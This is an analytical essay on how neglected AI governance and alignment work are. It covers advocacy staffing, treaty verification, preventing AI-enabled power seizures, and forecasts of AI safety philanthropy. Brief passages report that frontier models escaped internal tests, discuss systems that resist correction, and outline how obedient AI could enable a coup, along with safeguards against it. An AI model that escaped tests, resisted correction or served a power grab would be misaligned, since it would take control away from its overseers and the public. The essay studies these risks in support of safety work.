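Green-Lowe had a direct interest in the conclusion. The first post in his series was partly a fundraiser for CAIP, which most of the field's institutional donors had declined to fund, and the group closed within months. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* gives the same ratio in 2026 and recommends moving to one advocate per researcher, or even three. Its author also runs a think tank that does advocacy and appears to have reused Green-Lowe's figure, so it isn't independent confirmation.

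### Replies to the count

Green-Lowe tried to account for the objection that many researchers also advise officials. If 200 researchers spent a tenth of their time on advocacy and were half as effective per hour as full-time advocates, they would add the equivalent of 10 advocates. The ratio of researchers to advocates would still be about 180 to 65, or 2.8.

Readers raised the harder objection that research can make advocacy effective. One cited *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress that the American vice-president read. Most of the effort behind it went into research, which this reader thought was a large part of why it succeeded. The reader also thought that Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist, had more influence than a large number of dedicated advocates. Green-Lowe answered that the main text of *AI 2027* was itself advocacy, with the research on secondary pages, and that the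 tenth famous scientist to endorse a policy adds very little.

Another reader mostly agreed with him but pointed out that congressional staff ask hard questions, such as why developers can't just program in the goals they want. Someone who has only worked in government relations will struggle to answer. Some years of research may therefore be good training for an advocate, which is a stronger argument for moving experienced researchers into advocacy than for hiring lobbyists from other industries.

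Advocates also need concrete proposals. The 2026 post discusses Richard Ngo's argument that raising the alarm without them can backfire, because alarmed people may join the race or start new AI companies. Its author replies that plenty of proposals are ready. Green-Lowe had already listed eleven policies that academics had proposed, often years earlier, but that nobody had drafted in any detail. This suggests that drafting, like advocacy, is short of people.

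Green-Lowe was comparing two kinds of governance work, so his argument does not favor governance over alignment. When a reader objected that companies would readily adopt a good solution to alignment, he agreed that they would adopt most good technical ideas and said he had no complaint about technical research.

### Ambitious legislation in Washington

CAIP wrote model legislation for a licensing system in which independent auditors would evaluate advanced AI models. The draft also covered hardware security, liability and emergency powers. CAIP's staff held more than 400 meetings with congressional offices in two years, and three offices accepted its edits to their bills. After CAIP closed, one of Green-Lowe's former colleagues knew of no other advocacy group still developing an equally strong framework. Some legislators have since taken up part of the work. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal,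 for instance, introduced a bill that would require tests for loss of control before a model is released.

American law makes this work harder to fund. Groups that mainly lobby usually register as 501(c)(4) organisations, and gifts to them aren't tax-deductible. Many foundations, donor-advised funds and company matching schemes can't give to them, which the former colleague estimated rules out about 38% of American giving. He guessed that direct advocacy received around $20 million a year, or 2.5% of all AI safety funding, though he thought anything from 1% to 15% was possible. Public First's fundraising in 2026 has since made money much less scarce, at least for some kinds of advocacy.

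Some funders who could have paid were reluctant to, because they worried that clumsy advocacy would make AI safety a partisan issue or lock in a bad law. CAIP's failure is only weak evidence that they were too cautious, because the group had hired too quickly, put people in unsuitable jobs and lost two members of its founding team.

Suitable people are scarce too. According to Green-Lowe, most people who understand catastrophic AI risk in depth are computer scientists or philosophers, and very few of them have worked in politics. Experienced lobbyists often have families and mortgages, and won't join an organisation with only six months of funding. CAIP took a year to hire a team of ten. He suggests multi-year grants and professional recruiters, who charge about 20% of a new employee's salary.

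Some areas have few people simply because the field has overlooked them. In December 2024, Green-Lowe met with people from at least five congressional offices who were surprised to learn that existing whistleblower laws didn't cover AI developers. Few people in the field work on whistleblower support, although explaining a gap in the law to a congressional aide doesn't require rare qualifications.

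### International institutions

The 2026 post estimates that fewer than five core AI safety organisations spend any time engaging with the United Nations, apart from its Global Dialogue, a consultation on AI governance. In France, where the author's think tank CeSIA is active, perhaps five people meet policymakers and journalists about these risks. These figures are one person's impressions, but the author has spent two years doing this kind of work.

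Submissions to the Global Dialogue suggest that people rarely raise the subject. Of 1,534 written submissions, 518 contained "cyber", 15 contained "superintelligence" and one contained "takeover". Exact word searches miss submissions that express the idea differently, but a broader reading found that about 7% (roughly 107) raised something like loss of control. Fewer than 1% discussed extinction or a comparable catastrophe.

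Much of this gap exists because people overlooked it. Senior people often told the author that an institution was "already covered", but in some cases that meant one person had given one talk there in 2023. As far as the author knows, CeSIA was the first organisation to present on loss of control at three major international institutions. Starting this work doesn't always take a large team. Samuel Buteau, working alone for ControlAI in Canada, assembled a cross-party group of MPs who signed the group's statement, and parliamentary hearings on superintelligence followed. An advocate chose this example, so it doesn't show how often such efforts succeed.

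International bodies also tend to invite organisations with a technical reputation rather than pure advocacy groups. When around ten civil-society organisations drafted a joint submission to one consultation, they named no specific risk because they feared that officials would stop reading. CeSIA pushed for a list of risks and in the end declined to sign. A headcount of people working on catastrophic risk would include all these groups, even though their joint submission never mentioned it.

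The same shortage makes it harder to respond to a crisis. When Anthropic's Claude Mythos model drew attention to AI-assisted hacking in 2026, CeSIA tried to use the moment to discuss other dangers, but the author admits it was too slow. The officials it met were interested only in cyberattacks. Someone has to build contacts and write briefing papers before such an event, but very few people are free to do it.

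### Verifying an agreement between rivals

If the United States and China agreed to limit AI development, each would need a way to check that the other was complying. The method that researchers favour goes roughly like this:

1. A data centre's operator declares what its chips have been doing.
2. Network taps, which are devices outside the chips, record the traffic between them.
3. Inspectors rerun some of the declared work on a separate, closely guarded cluster.
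4. They compare the results with the record, without taking away the model or its training data.

According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), most of the specific problems in verifying such agreements were receiving little or no work in early 2025. Ordinary computer security doesn't solve them, because chip designers, manufacturers, cloud companies and users might all be helping their government to cheat. Funders granted $4.1 million in 2024 for one approach, which builds the checks into the hardware. At $250,000 a person, that would pay about 16 people for a year.

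The field has grown since. *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes a Berkeley workshop of about 40 people from companies, think tanks, universities and nonprofits, and calls the field tiny and short of both talent and money. The workforce could be smaller or larger than 40, since some participants had other jobs and some specialists presumably did not attend. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* reports that two firms, Amodo and Lucid Computing, are building and testing trial systems on racks of AI chips. Both firms would benefit commercially if governments wanted such systems.

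People were slow to organise this work, and it is also hard. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes verification research as nascent and gives only rough estimates of which mechanisms are feasible. A year later, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026) was still trying to establish where researchers agreed on the field's objectives and the threats it should plan for. The engineering requires specialists in data-centre networks, cryptography and programmable chips, and a system that rival governments will trust also has to withstand their best hackers.

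Pay will make recruitment hard if a treaty ever creates an AI inspectorate. AMC Insights (2026), from Uppsala University, puts the pay of nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, compared with $500,000 to $3 million for senior machine learning engineers at frontier developers. AI companies would want to hire the same people as the inspectorate, whereas arms-control inspectors come from fields with few private employers. AI inspectors would also need more judgment, because sarin has no civilian use but the same cluster of chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon.

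The gap is widest on the Chinese side. The workshop's participants concluded that China had an emerging AI safety community but essentially nobody working on treaty verification. Outsiders can't easily fix this, because the work needs people Chinese officials trust. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which has 12 authors from China, the United States and elsewhere, examined how the two countries might cooperate on verification. This is some progress, but a joint paper is much less than a staffed research programme.

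Some people doubt that the shortage matters most in verification. Workshop participants did not agree on whether a proven verification system would change political leaders' decisions. CeSIA's head thinks basic methods are good enough to start with and that a lack of political will is the larger obstacle. The argument for starting verification work early is that hardware takes time to build and test, while leaders might suddenly agree to a limit and want to check compliance within months.

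### Preventing a seizure of power

*Extreme power concentration*, by a researcher at EuroSafeAI, estimates that perhaps a dozen people work full-time on preventing the use of AI to seize power. It names Forethought, Formation Research and EuroSafeAI as the main organisations. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* estimates that a few dozen people in a handful of organisations work on the problem, fewer of them full-time, so the two estimates are compatible.

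A coup leader has always needed many other people to cooperate, and soldiers can refuse to fire or officials can delay. AI systems that obey one person could remove the need for that cooperation. Possible safeguards include requiring several people to authorise any major action, training models to follow the law even when their operator tells them to break it, and letting outsiders audit whom a model serves. Some of what political scientists have learned about how rulers prevent coups could also help to protect institutions from rulers.

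Most people who know about the problem seem to agree that it is serious and that few people work on it, but many of them don't know what to do. 80,000 Hours similarly says that nobody can yet tell what works because so little has been tried. A newcomer may therefore take a long time to find a useful project. The grantmaker Longview has asked for proposals on exactly this subject, so a lack of money doesn't fully explain why so few people work on it.

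The problem also doesn't fit clearly within any one profession. Alignment researchers usually try to make a model obey its operator, which doesn't help if the operator is the danger. Specialists in democracy know how power becomes concentrated, but few of them study AI.

### How small is small enough?

A small headcount makes part of a field attractive only if that part matters enough. Under logarithmic returns, the value of adding one more person is k/R, where R is the part's current headcount and k is a constant for its scale and solvability. A part with 2.5% of the field's staff is therefore a better choice than the field's average if it has more than 2.5% of the field's total k. The last column of the table gives this break-even share for several parts, using McAleese's total of 489.

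| Part of governance | Rough number of people | Break-even share of total k |
|---|---|---|
| Advocacy in the United States, 2025 | 56 | 11% |
| Treaty verification, by workshop attendance | 40 | 8% |
| Seizure of power, including part-time | 36 | 7% |
| Seizure of power, full-time only | 12 | 2.5% |
| Whistleblower support and watchdogs | 6 | 1.2% |
| Meeting policymakers and journalists in France | 5 | 1% |

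The 36 stands for "a few dozen". The percentages are very rough because many of the people in the table are not on McAleese's list and some work only part-time.

The test favours work on seizures of power. If such a seizure accounts for a third of the harm that governance could prevent, the work would have to be about 13 times less solvable than average for another full-time person to do less good there than elsewhere. Counting each part-time worker as full-time lowers that figure to between four and five. The work might be that difficult, but nobody has tried enough to know. The case for verification is less clear, because its value depends heavily on whether governments sign an agreement.

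### Thin parts of technical alignment

Alignment looks just as uneven when we divide it this finely. In Arb's review of research from 2025, only 13 of 772 outputs concerned safety by construction, which means designing systems so that certain dangerous behaviours are impossible from the start. If staff were distributed like publications, about 10 of McAleese's 604 technical people would be working on it, about as many as work full-time on the risk of seizures of power. The real number could well be higher, because theoretical work often takes longer to publish.

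Corrigibility is another example. A system that resists correction could make an ordinary mistake by its developers permanent, yet few of the research agendas in the review address this problem. Researchers have known about it for years, but it is hard to state precisely and success would be hard to demonstrate on current models, so it doesn't suit a short fellowship or a company's product schedule.

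Comparing the most understaffed part of governance with the whole of alignment, or the reverse, would therefore be unfair. The gaps in the two fields also differ somewhat in kind. The understaffed parts of alignment are mostly hard intellectual problems that need unusual research talent and may have no solution. Governance has some of those too, but it also has gaps that a competent and persistent person could start to fill within months, such as by briefing a parliament that nobody has briefed on these risks.

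Some of the governance areas with the fewest people also need technical staff. The verification workshop's author wants to recruit cryptographers, hardware security specialists and machine learning engineers as well as diplomats. The safeguards against a seizure of power include methods for training and auditing models. An engineer could work on either without dealing with legislators.

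## How will future money and people change the comparison?

New money will probably make technical safety research and policy research much less neglected within a few years. Advocates of strict rules are likely to get less of it, because many of the new donors can't legally pay for lobbying, and others owe their wealth to the companies that such rules would restrict. Alignment may stay short of experienced researchers even when it has plenty of money. These changes matter to anyone choosing a field today, since most of their career will come after the money arrives.

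### When early work is worth more

If many people will soon join a field, work done now is less valuable if they would have done it anyway, but more valuable if it has to come first or makes them more useful. The philosopher Toby Ord weighed these effects against each other in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014).

Ord's main reason for waiting is what he calls nearsightedness. Someone who spends ten years on one approach to AI safety may find that it addressed the wrong part of the problem, that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway, or that regulating AI research mattered more. He thought specific research done early could easily be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

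Other kinds of work are better done early. Changing a field's direction does more good the sooner it happens, and people who gain skills or political influence early can use them for longer. An hour spent recruiting others might produce a hundred hours of later work. Some projects also have stages that must be done in order, though Ord was least sure how much this last reason mattered.

Suppose a field has 500 people, and new money will increase that to 2,000 in two years. If returns are logarithmic and k is 1,000, a year of ordinary work is worth 2 units of good today and 0.5 units after the expansion. A year spent now on a project that the newcomers would have done anyway frees one of them for other work, so it is worth about 0.5 units plus the benefit of having the result sooner. A year spent setting up a training course that makes each of the 1,500 newcomers 1% more productive for a year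 adds 15 person-years, worth 7.5 units.

If the money never comes, the course is worth nothing and the ordinary project is worth its full 2 units. In this example, preparing for the newcomers is the better bet if they have more than about a 22% chance of arriving.

In 2014, Ord advised the field to focus on growth and direction for about a decade and then do more of the specific research. He assumed that most of the risk from AI was 25 to 35 years away. That decade is over, and dangerous systems may arrive much sooner than he assumed, so his argument supports far more direct work now than it did then.

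Both alignment and governance have work that needs to come early, so the argument doesn't favour either as a whole. Alignment needs people who can supervise junior researchers, and governance needs treaty-verification hardware and contacts with officials.

### What funders expect to give in 2026

Philanthropic funding for AI safety may roughly triple in 2026. The table shows what the main funders gave in 2025 and what they looked likely to give in 2026, as of mid-2026.

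| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion | Estimate |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | Extrapolation from the first half of the year |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million | Extrapolation from $130 million in grants so far |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million | The funder's stated plan |
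| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million | Middle of the funder's planned range |
| Smaller funders | $29 million | $50 million | Mostly estimates |
| **Total** | **about $550 million** | **about $1.8 billion** | |

The three largest 2026 figures are the least certain. Longview, which advises wealthy donors, directed about $177 million in the first half of the year, and the table doubles that to estimate the full year. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns about a quarter of OpenAI, pledged $1 billion, according to Fortune's *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion* (March 2026), but that sum also has to pay for medical research and other causes.

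Coefficient's $1 billion for AI safety looks too high. The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* reports that Coefficient expects to give away $2 billion in 2026, about half of it to global health charities that GiveWell recommends. Spending $1 billion on AI safety would use up the other half, and Coefficient has around ten other causes to support.

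The 2025 figures are also rough. Coefficient's $400 million leaves out unpublished grants but includes a fund that covers other catastrophic risks. Some money is counted twice because one funder gave it through another. Still, even if Coefficient gives only $600 million, the total will be about two and a half times what it was in 2025. If returns are logarithmic, one more dollar would then do about 40% as much good as a year earlier, unless the field also became better at using money.

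### The wealth behind the forecasts

Much larger sums could follow. Ransohoff (2026), in *The third wave of American philanthropy*, estimated that three groups of owners hold about $370 billion in new philanthropic assets:

- The OpenAI Foundation has 26% of a company worth $850 billion, or about $220 billion.
- Anthropic's seven founders have pledged 80% of a stake of roughly 13%. With the company worth $900 billion, that comes to about $90 billion.
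- Anthropic's employees might give about $60 billion, partly because the company matches their donations.

If these owners spent 10% a year, they would give away $37 billion annually. Ransohoff thought the figure could approach $100 billion if both companies doubled in value and the owners spent 15%. She warned that the companies could do poorly or the donors could spend cautiously. These figures cover giving to all causes, from malaria to the arts, so only part of the money would go to AI safety.

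The amount expected from Anthropic's founders has already grown a great deal. In March, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* valued their pledge at $37.8 billion. Anthropic went public on 19 November and raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). Its shares opened at $111.50, which briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion (Constantin, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, 2026), and closed at just over $97 (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026). At the closing price, the company was worth roughly $1.75 trillion, and if the founders still own 13%, their pledge is worth about $180 billion.

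Some of this wealth is now available to give. *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (Dina, 2026) reports that staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day. *Anthropic Is Pressing on With Thursday IPO, Despite a Spooked Market* (Barmann, 2026) reports that OpenAI has put off its own listing, probably until 2027.

It is less certain that the owners will spend 10% a year. In Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, called that rate "not a crazy assumption" but thought the range of outcomes was very wide. Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford, pointed out that in earlier waves of new wealth even the rich tended to give only 1% to 1.5% a year. At 1.5%, Ransohoff's $370 billion would produce less than $6 billion a year.

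Reich was especially worried about donor-advised funds, which give donors the whole tax deduction immediately but let them choose the charities later, with no deadline. American accounts hold over $300 billion, and only about a quarter of that reaches charities each year (Fortune, 2026). That average is far above what foundations usually pay out, but some donors leave their money untouched for decades. Anthropic's staff are mostly young and busy, so many of them may put off deciding. The founders' pledges also aren't legally binding.

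But people who expect AI to transform the world within ten years have an unusually strong reason to spend now. Reich made this point too, and thought Ransohoff's figure could be far too low.

### How much could the field use?

In July 2026, PierreChuzeville (2026), in *AI safety philanthropic capital*, published a model of how much of this wealth might reach AI safety, narrowly defined. It works like a funnel:

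1. Start with the gross assets, which the model puts at $310.7 billion, mainly because it assumes much less from Anthropic's employees than Ransohoff does.
2. Estimate how much of this the owners can turn into cash, and when.
3. Estimate how much they will pay out each year.
4. Take the share that will go to AI safety and not to other causes.
5. Compare the result with the field's absorptive capacity, meaning the amount it can put to good use that year.

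In the central scenario, annual funding rises from $0.41 billion in 2027 to $6.84 billion in 2028 and then stays flat until 2035. But the field can use only $0.92 billion of it well in 2028. About $20 billion accumulates by the end of 2032, and the field can't use a full year's funding well until 2033.

The post presents this as a scenario, not a forecast, and the result depends mostly on a few assumptions. The jump happens in 2028 because the post assumes both companies' shares will become easy to sell then. Anthropic is already public, so some of the money could come sooner. If the founders owned one more percentage point of Anthropic, annual funding would rise by about $326 million, which is more than the model's figure for the entire field in 2025.

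That 2025 figure is $220 million, about 40% of the $550 million in the funders' table. Most of the difference probably comes from scope. The model is meant to count only strict AI safety work, while the table includes grants for other catastrophic risks, AI welfare and AI misuse. The table also counts some money twice. The forecast 2028 funding is therefore "31 times" today's only under the narrow definition. Dividing $6.84 billion by $550 million gives about 12, but that compares a narrow forecast with a broad starting point.

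The two sets of figures are still hard to reconcile. If strict AI safety gets the same share of the 2026 money as in 2025, it will receive about $0.7 billion this year. That is more than the model's forecast for 2027 and not far below its estimate of what the field can use in 2028. Either the field's capacity is growing faster than in the model, or funders will miss their targets or spend some of the money badly.

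The model's assumptions about later years are optimistic, though. Capacity would have to grow by almost 50% a year to go from $0.92 billion in 2028 to $14.86 billion in 2035, while McAleese's staff counts grew by only 21% to 30% a year. If capacity grew by 30% a year, the field wouldn't catch up until 2036, and about $33 billion would have accumulated by then. Capacity could well grow faster than headcount, because higher salaries and more computing power can absorb money without extra staff, but growth of 50% a year would be hard to sustain for seven years.

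### Too few people to give the money away

Grantmakers also have to find good projects and check them. The Counterfactual, a blog whose author wants much more spending on politics, puts the number of AI safety grantmakers at 30 to 60 worldwide. If together they had $1.8 billion a year to give away, each would be responsible for $30 million to $60 million.

Coefficient's experience suggests that grantmakers have been scarcer than good projects. Its technical safety team gave $140 million in 2025 with three people investigating grants. The team roughly tripled in size over a year and made about three times as many grants, and it judged that each dollar still did about as much good. If projects had been scarcer, the extra grants should have done noticeably less good. The team isn't a neutral judge of its own grants, but this is some of the only evidence on the question.

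The shortage affects governance as well. Coefficient paused an open call for AI governance proposals, partly to give its staff more time to seek out projects themselves. This will make it harder for small groups that nobody at a large foundation knows to get funding, and governance has many such groups. A technical group with a track record can more easily take a large grant. Redwood Research, for example, received $36.6 million from Coefficient in November 2025.

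### The rise in attention

Public interest in AI risk rose sharply in the second half of 2026. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* describes how models from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped internal tests that summer. In late July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools to pace automated AI development.

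On 8 September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years as a researcher there and at OpenAI, and said both companies cared more about beating rivals than about safety, according to PBS. He left two months before any of his shares would have vested, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports, so critics couldn't easily accuse him of talking up the company's value. His post had over 115 million views by the next day. Fortune (2026) compares this with 6.1 million for a very similar post by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in 2024, and about 1 million for one by another Anthropic researcher in February 2026.

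Later that month Dario Amodei called for a slowdown, and OpenAI's Sam Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk supported him. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) describes companies moving at full speed while practically begging for regulation or a global pause.

Views don't measure career changes, but if even one view in 100,000 led someone to join the field, that would add 1,150 people, slightly more than McAleese's whole count for 2025. Most of them could help with governance sooner than with alignment. A reader alarmed by Coxon's post can write to a legislator the same day, and a lawyer or campaign organiser can move into AI advocacy within months, but someone with no technical background would need years to become an alignment researcher. The letter and the executives' calls also point towards governance, since both concern the pace of development,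 which companies find hard to slow on their own.

### What the new donors can and will fund

The American laws that keep many foundations and donor-advised funds from paying lobbying groups will also apply to much of the new money. By Ransohoff's figures, the OpenAI Foundation and the employees hold about three quarters of the new assets, so most of the money is in charitable accounts or being moved into them. Charities also can't support election candidates, so Good Ventures, the foundation that supplies most of Coefficient's money, can't pay for campaigns.

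These laws limit charitable funding for the lobbying that turns research into law, but charities can still fund governance research. A think tank that studies treaty verification can take the same grants as an interpretability lab. The shortage of advocates relative to researchers in governance could therefore get worse even as the field's total budget grows.

Individuals can still give their after-tax income to political causes. By March 2026, Anthropic's employees had given $401,250 to four candidates who favour AI safety, according to Transformer. That is much less than they could put into charitable funds.

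Donors whose wealth comes from AI companies also have a conflict of interest. If a strict law cut Anthropic's value by 10%, the founders' pledge would shrink by about $18 billion, over 30 times what all the funders in the table gave in 2025. Even a donor who cares only about reducing risk might hesitate to support it, because they could tell themselves the money would do more good than the law. Transformer expects little of the money to go to groups that want to pause AI development, such as PauseAI, and more to go to evaluations, alignment research and what it calls pragmatic governance frameworks.

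This prediction could be wrong. Anthropic has paid for advocacy of AI safeguards, and more than a thousand company employees signed the July letter. Berger also expects the new donors to follow organisations like Coefficient well under half the time, so some of them will probably fund work that established grantmakers avoid. But people who support moderate safeguards may still be unwilling to fund a campaign to stop their employer's main project.

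The conflict of interest can also leave part of the technical side underfunded. To protect its independence, the evaluator METR refuses donations from AI companies and their executives. If other evaluators did the same, the groups best placed to check Anthropic's claims would gain the least from its staff's donations.

### Which area could stay short?

The case that governance is more neglected relies on these legal limits and conflicts of interest, and on how easily technical research can spend money. A safety lab can buy a large computing cluster with a single contract, and automated researchers like those Chen and colleagues built can use some of that computing power to do alignment work. A policy group has nothing comparable to buy, because its main cost is people. Berger told Semafor that government AI safety institutes in Britain and the United States have struggled to keep their staff,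 but philanthropists can't raise civil servants' pay. The OpenAI Foundation's AI programme covers biosecurity, cybersecurity, model safety and AI's effects on young people, none of which is mainly about legislation.

The Counterfactual argues almost the opposite: research can't use billions of dollars, because only a few thousand people work on AI risk, but media and politics can, because people in those industries already know how to spend that much. Barack Obama's 2012 re-election campaign spent $1.1 billion, and a 30-second Super Bowl advert costs $10 million. On this view, politics has the most room for new money, although the law keeps much of the money out.

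This argument shows that advocates could spend billions, but they might not spend the money well. The same essay describes *The AI Doc*, a film by an Oscar-winning director that received excellent reviews but sold only about 64,000 tickets in American cinemas. The author blames its distribution, noting that *The Social Dilemma*, a film about technology companies, reached 100 million households through a streaming service. That may be right, but advocates would probably have a few expensive failures before learning what works.

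Alignment may stay short of experienced researchers because more funding can't produce them quickly. The Counterfactual proposes hiring senior researchers away from AI companies at $500,000 to $1 million a year. That could work for some, but $100 million would pay for only 100 to 200 people for a year, and the companies can raise their offers. Training new researchers takes years and takes up the time of the few people able to teach them. Governance can recruit from much larger professions, such as law, diplomacy and campaigning.

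Small differences in growth could therefore leave governance with more people than the technical side. If the technical side grew by 25% a year from about 600 people and governance grew by 60% a year from 500, governance would have 1,280 people after two years and the technical side about 940. These growth rates are invented, but a wave of public concern could produce something like them. If technical grants went mostly to computing power, funding totals would hide the change, because technical research would look crowded when measured by money but still be short of people.

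The forecasts favour advocacy for a donor who can legally pay for lobbying, since most of the new money can't be spent on it. They are less helpful to someone choosing a career. A capable alignment researcher may become more valuable as computing budgets grow, unless automated systems take over the work first. A policy researcher will have more money but also more colleagues, and an advocate may have too few funders and too many rivals for jobs.

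This money is risky to plan around. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, nonprofits that had counted on grants promised by its charitable arm, the Future Fund, were in serious trouble. Anthropic has real customers and revenue, so there is little reason to expect a repeat of FTX's fraud, but Anthropic's shares could still fall a long way. The groups that had expanded on AI wealth would then have to cut the most, and on present expectations these would mostly be technical groups. Advocates of strict rules would lose less because they had received less.

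## When does neglectedness mislead about where more effort helps?

A field's small headcount can be a poor guide to where one more person would help. Well-informed people may have avoided the field for good reason, the field may be too small for a newcomer to achieve much, or the job on offer may be unlike most of the field's work. All three happen in AI risk work. Headcounts are especially misleading for governance, where work may achieve little until it passes a political threshold, and for beginners in alignment, where senior researchers are scarce.

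### What other people's choices reveal

Suppose you think two fields are equally important and equally solvable, but one has a quarter of the other's staff. Other people may have overlooked the smaller field, or they may know something about it that you don't.

An EA Forum post from 2018 models this by dividing a field's merit, meaning its importance and tractability combined, into a part you know about and a part you don't:

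impact = (m + u) × ln(r)

Here m is the known merit, u is the unknown merit, which can be negative, and r is the amount of resources other people have put in. One more unit of resources is therefore worth (m + u)/r.

If other people chose fields at random, you could learn nothing about u from r, and your best estimate would be m/r, the usual logarithmic rule. But if they can see part of u and avoid fields where it is low, a small r is a sign that u is negative. In the example below, you think both fields have a merit of 1,000.

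| What other people know about u | True merit, field of 200 | True merit, field of 800 | One more person in the small field | One more person in the large field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000 | 1,000 | 5 | 1.25 |
| Something | 600 | 1,200 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Everything | 400 | 1,600 | 2 | 2 |

In the bottom row, the limiting case, everyone shares your values and knows the facts, so neglectedness doesn't predict where more effort helps. Fields with no resources would be worse than the rest, because people would have stayed away only if even the first dollar did less good there than the last dollar elsewhere.

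AI safety philanthropy is closer to this case than most giving. A few funders who care about catastrophe supply most of the money and pay for both technical and policy work, so their choices are some evidence of where more effort helps. Company spending on alignment is much weaker evidence because companies have commercial motives. The gap between the two fields is also small. With logarithmic returns, and 604 people in technical work against 500 in governance, one more person in governance is about 20% more valuable than one more in technical work. Funders would need only slightly better information than yours to cancel that out.

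The reasons for a shortage matter more than its size. American tax law keeps many foundations from paying lobbyists, which has no bearing on whether lobbying works. Some funders also avoided advocacy because they feared it would backfire, and that judgement about merit deserves some weight. In alignment, those who understand corrigibility best care about it as much as anyone, yet few people work on it, probably because they don't know how to make progress. The objection that neglectedness misleads is therefore stronger against the neglected parts of alignment than against advocacy.

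### Looking for differences in values

One way to correct for this is to look for fields that are neglected because other people's values differ from yours. In the model, you would predict each field's resources from that difference alone and use the prediction in place of r. If a field has few resources only because others don't care about its results, the shortage is not evidence of a hidden flaw, and the full logarithmic advantage applies again. 80,000 Hours uses this reasoning for its rule that if you care K times as much as society about an outcome, working on it is about K times as effective.

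To estimate K, you need to know how much society cares. 80,000 Hours suggests inferring this from simpler choices. Suppose a disaster would kill 1,000 people and destroy $1 billion of property, and society normally pays up to $10 million to prevent one death. By its own standards, society should pay up to $11 billion to prevent the disaster. If it spends far less, it must either have overlooked the problem or doubt that the money would help, since its own values would justify spending more.

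Alignment and governance are meant to prevent the same catastrophes, so the repair helps in choosing between them mainly where funders dislike the remedy itself. AI companies have reasons to avoid paying for enforceable limits on their own power, whether or not those limits would work. That supports governance, especially work to prevent seizures of power. It also supports alignment work on failures that customers will never notice, but not alignment work that makes today's products more reliable.

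Neglect caused by ignorance may also end sooner than neglect caused by indifference. A legislator who has never heard of loss of control may take an interest after one good briefing, and others may then join without further help. Someone who puts little value on people born in the next century is harder to persuade. Where ignorance is the cause, a short campaign to bring in more people could do more good than a career spent on the problem itself.

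### Fields that are too small

Šimčikas (2020), in *A cause can be too neglected*, describes looking into the welfare of baitfish, of fish bred to stock lakes and of rodents fed to pet snakes. Hardly anyone seemed to be working on these problems, and he first thought this was purely an advantage. He later decided that it was also a drawback, because someone has to pay the costs of starting:

- Nobody has built up the basic knowledge.
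- A new organisation's staff are all beginners, with no one to teach them.
- Supporters have to be persuaded to care about a problem they have never heard of.

Someone who wants to fund a suicide hotline, by contrast, can give to an existing one or hire people who have run one before. Šimčikas considers this only a minor argument against starting something new, and says that what people learn from trying can outweigh it. He also advises judging a new cause by what it could achieve once it is past the start-up stage.

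Returns in such a field may follow an S-shaped curve. The curve is nearly flat at first, while people are learning the basics and building tools. It then becomes steep as newcomers put those tools to use, and flattens again once they have done the best projects. A simple formula with this shape is:

V = 1,000 × R² / (R² + 500²)

R is the number of people and V is the total good they do, up to 1,000 units. The table's last column shows what the logarithmic rule would predict if it were correct for a field of 500 people.

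| People in the field | Total good done | One more person, S-curve | One more person, logarithmic rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 0.39 | 10 |
| 200 | 138 | 1.19 | 2.5 |
| 500 | 500 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 800 | 0.32 | 0.5 |
| 2,000 | 941 | 0.06 | 0.25 |

Adding one person to the field of 50 does less than half as much good as adding one to the field of 500. Under the logarithmic rule, adding a person to the smaller field would do ten times as much good, which overstates the relative value by a factor of about 25.

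The answer changes for a funder who can hire 500 people at once. These hires would each do about 1.1 units of good on average in the field of 50, but only 0.6 in the field of 500. The large funder therefore does more good by choosing the small field, while someone joining alone does more by choosing the large one, unless they expect others to follow. Several small donors can act like one large funder by pledging money on condition that the total reaches a target.

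The two main fields are probably past the flat part of the curve, because they have hundreds of people, established methods and organisations that can employ newcomers. 80,000 Hours thinks increasing returns are possible only at very small scales within a problem area. It is unsure of them even there, because the first people to try something learn whether it is worth doing. Increasing returns are more likely for the dozen people working full-time on seizures of power, or the few dozen working on treaty verification. The value of adding one more person to either group could be much lower than k/R, at least until others join.

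Skills from other fields can reduce the work needed to get started. A reader told Šimčikas that animal advocates already knew how to run campaigns against companies. He replied that few of bait sellers' customers care about animal welfare, but that experience lobbying legislators would carry over. AI governance can also draw on established professions. Someone who has drafted pollution laws can learn to draft a law on testing AI models. A verification team can learn from nuclear inspectors, but it will have to build equipment for checking what a cluster of chips has been computing, because the inspectors have none.

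### Too few people to teach the newcomers

Alignment has plenty of willing beginners but too few people to teach them. MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and found that a lack of senior researchers led organisations to hire very selectively and kept promising candidates out of the field. Automation was making this worse by raising the standard human researchers had to meet.

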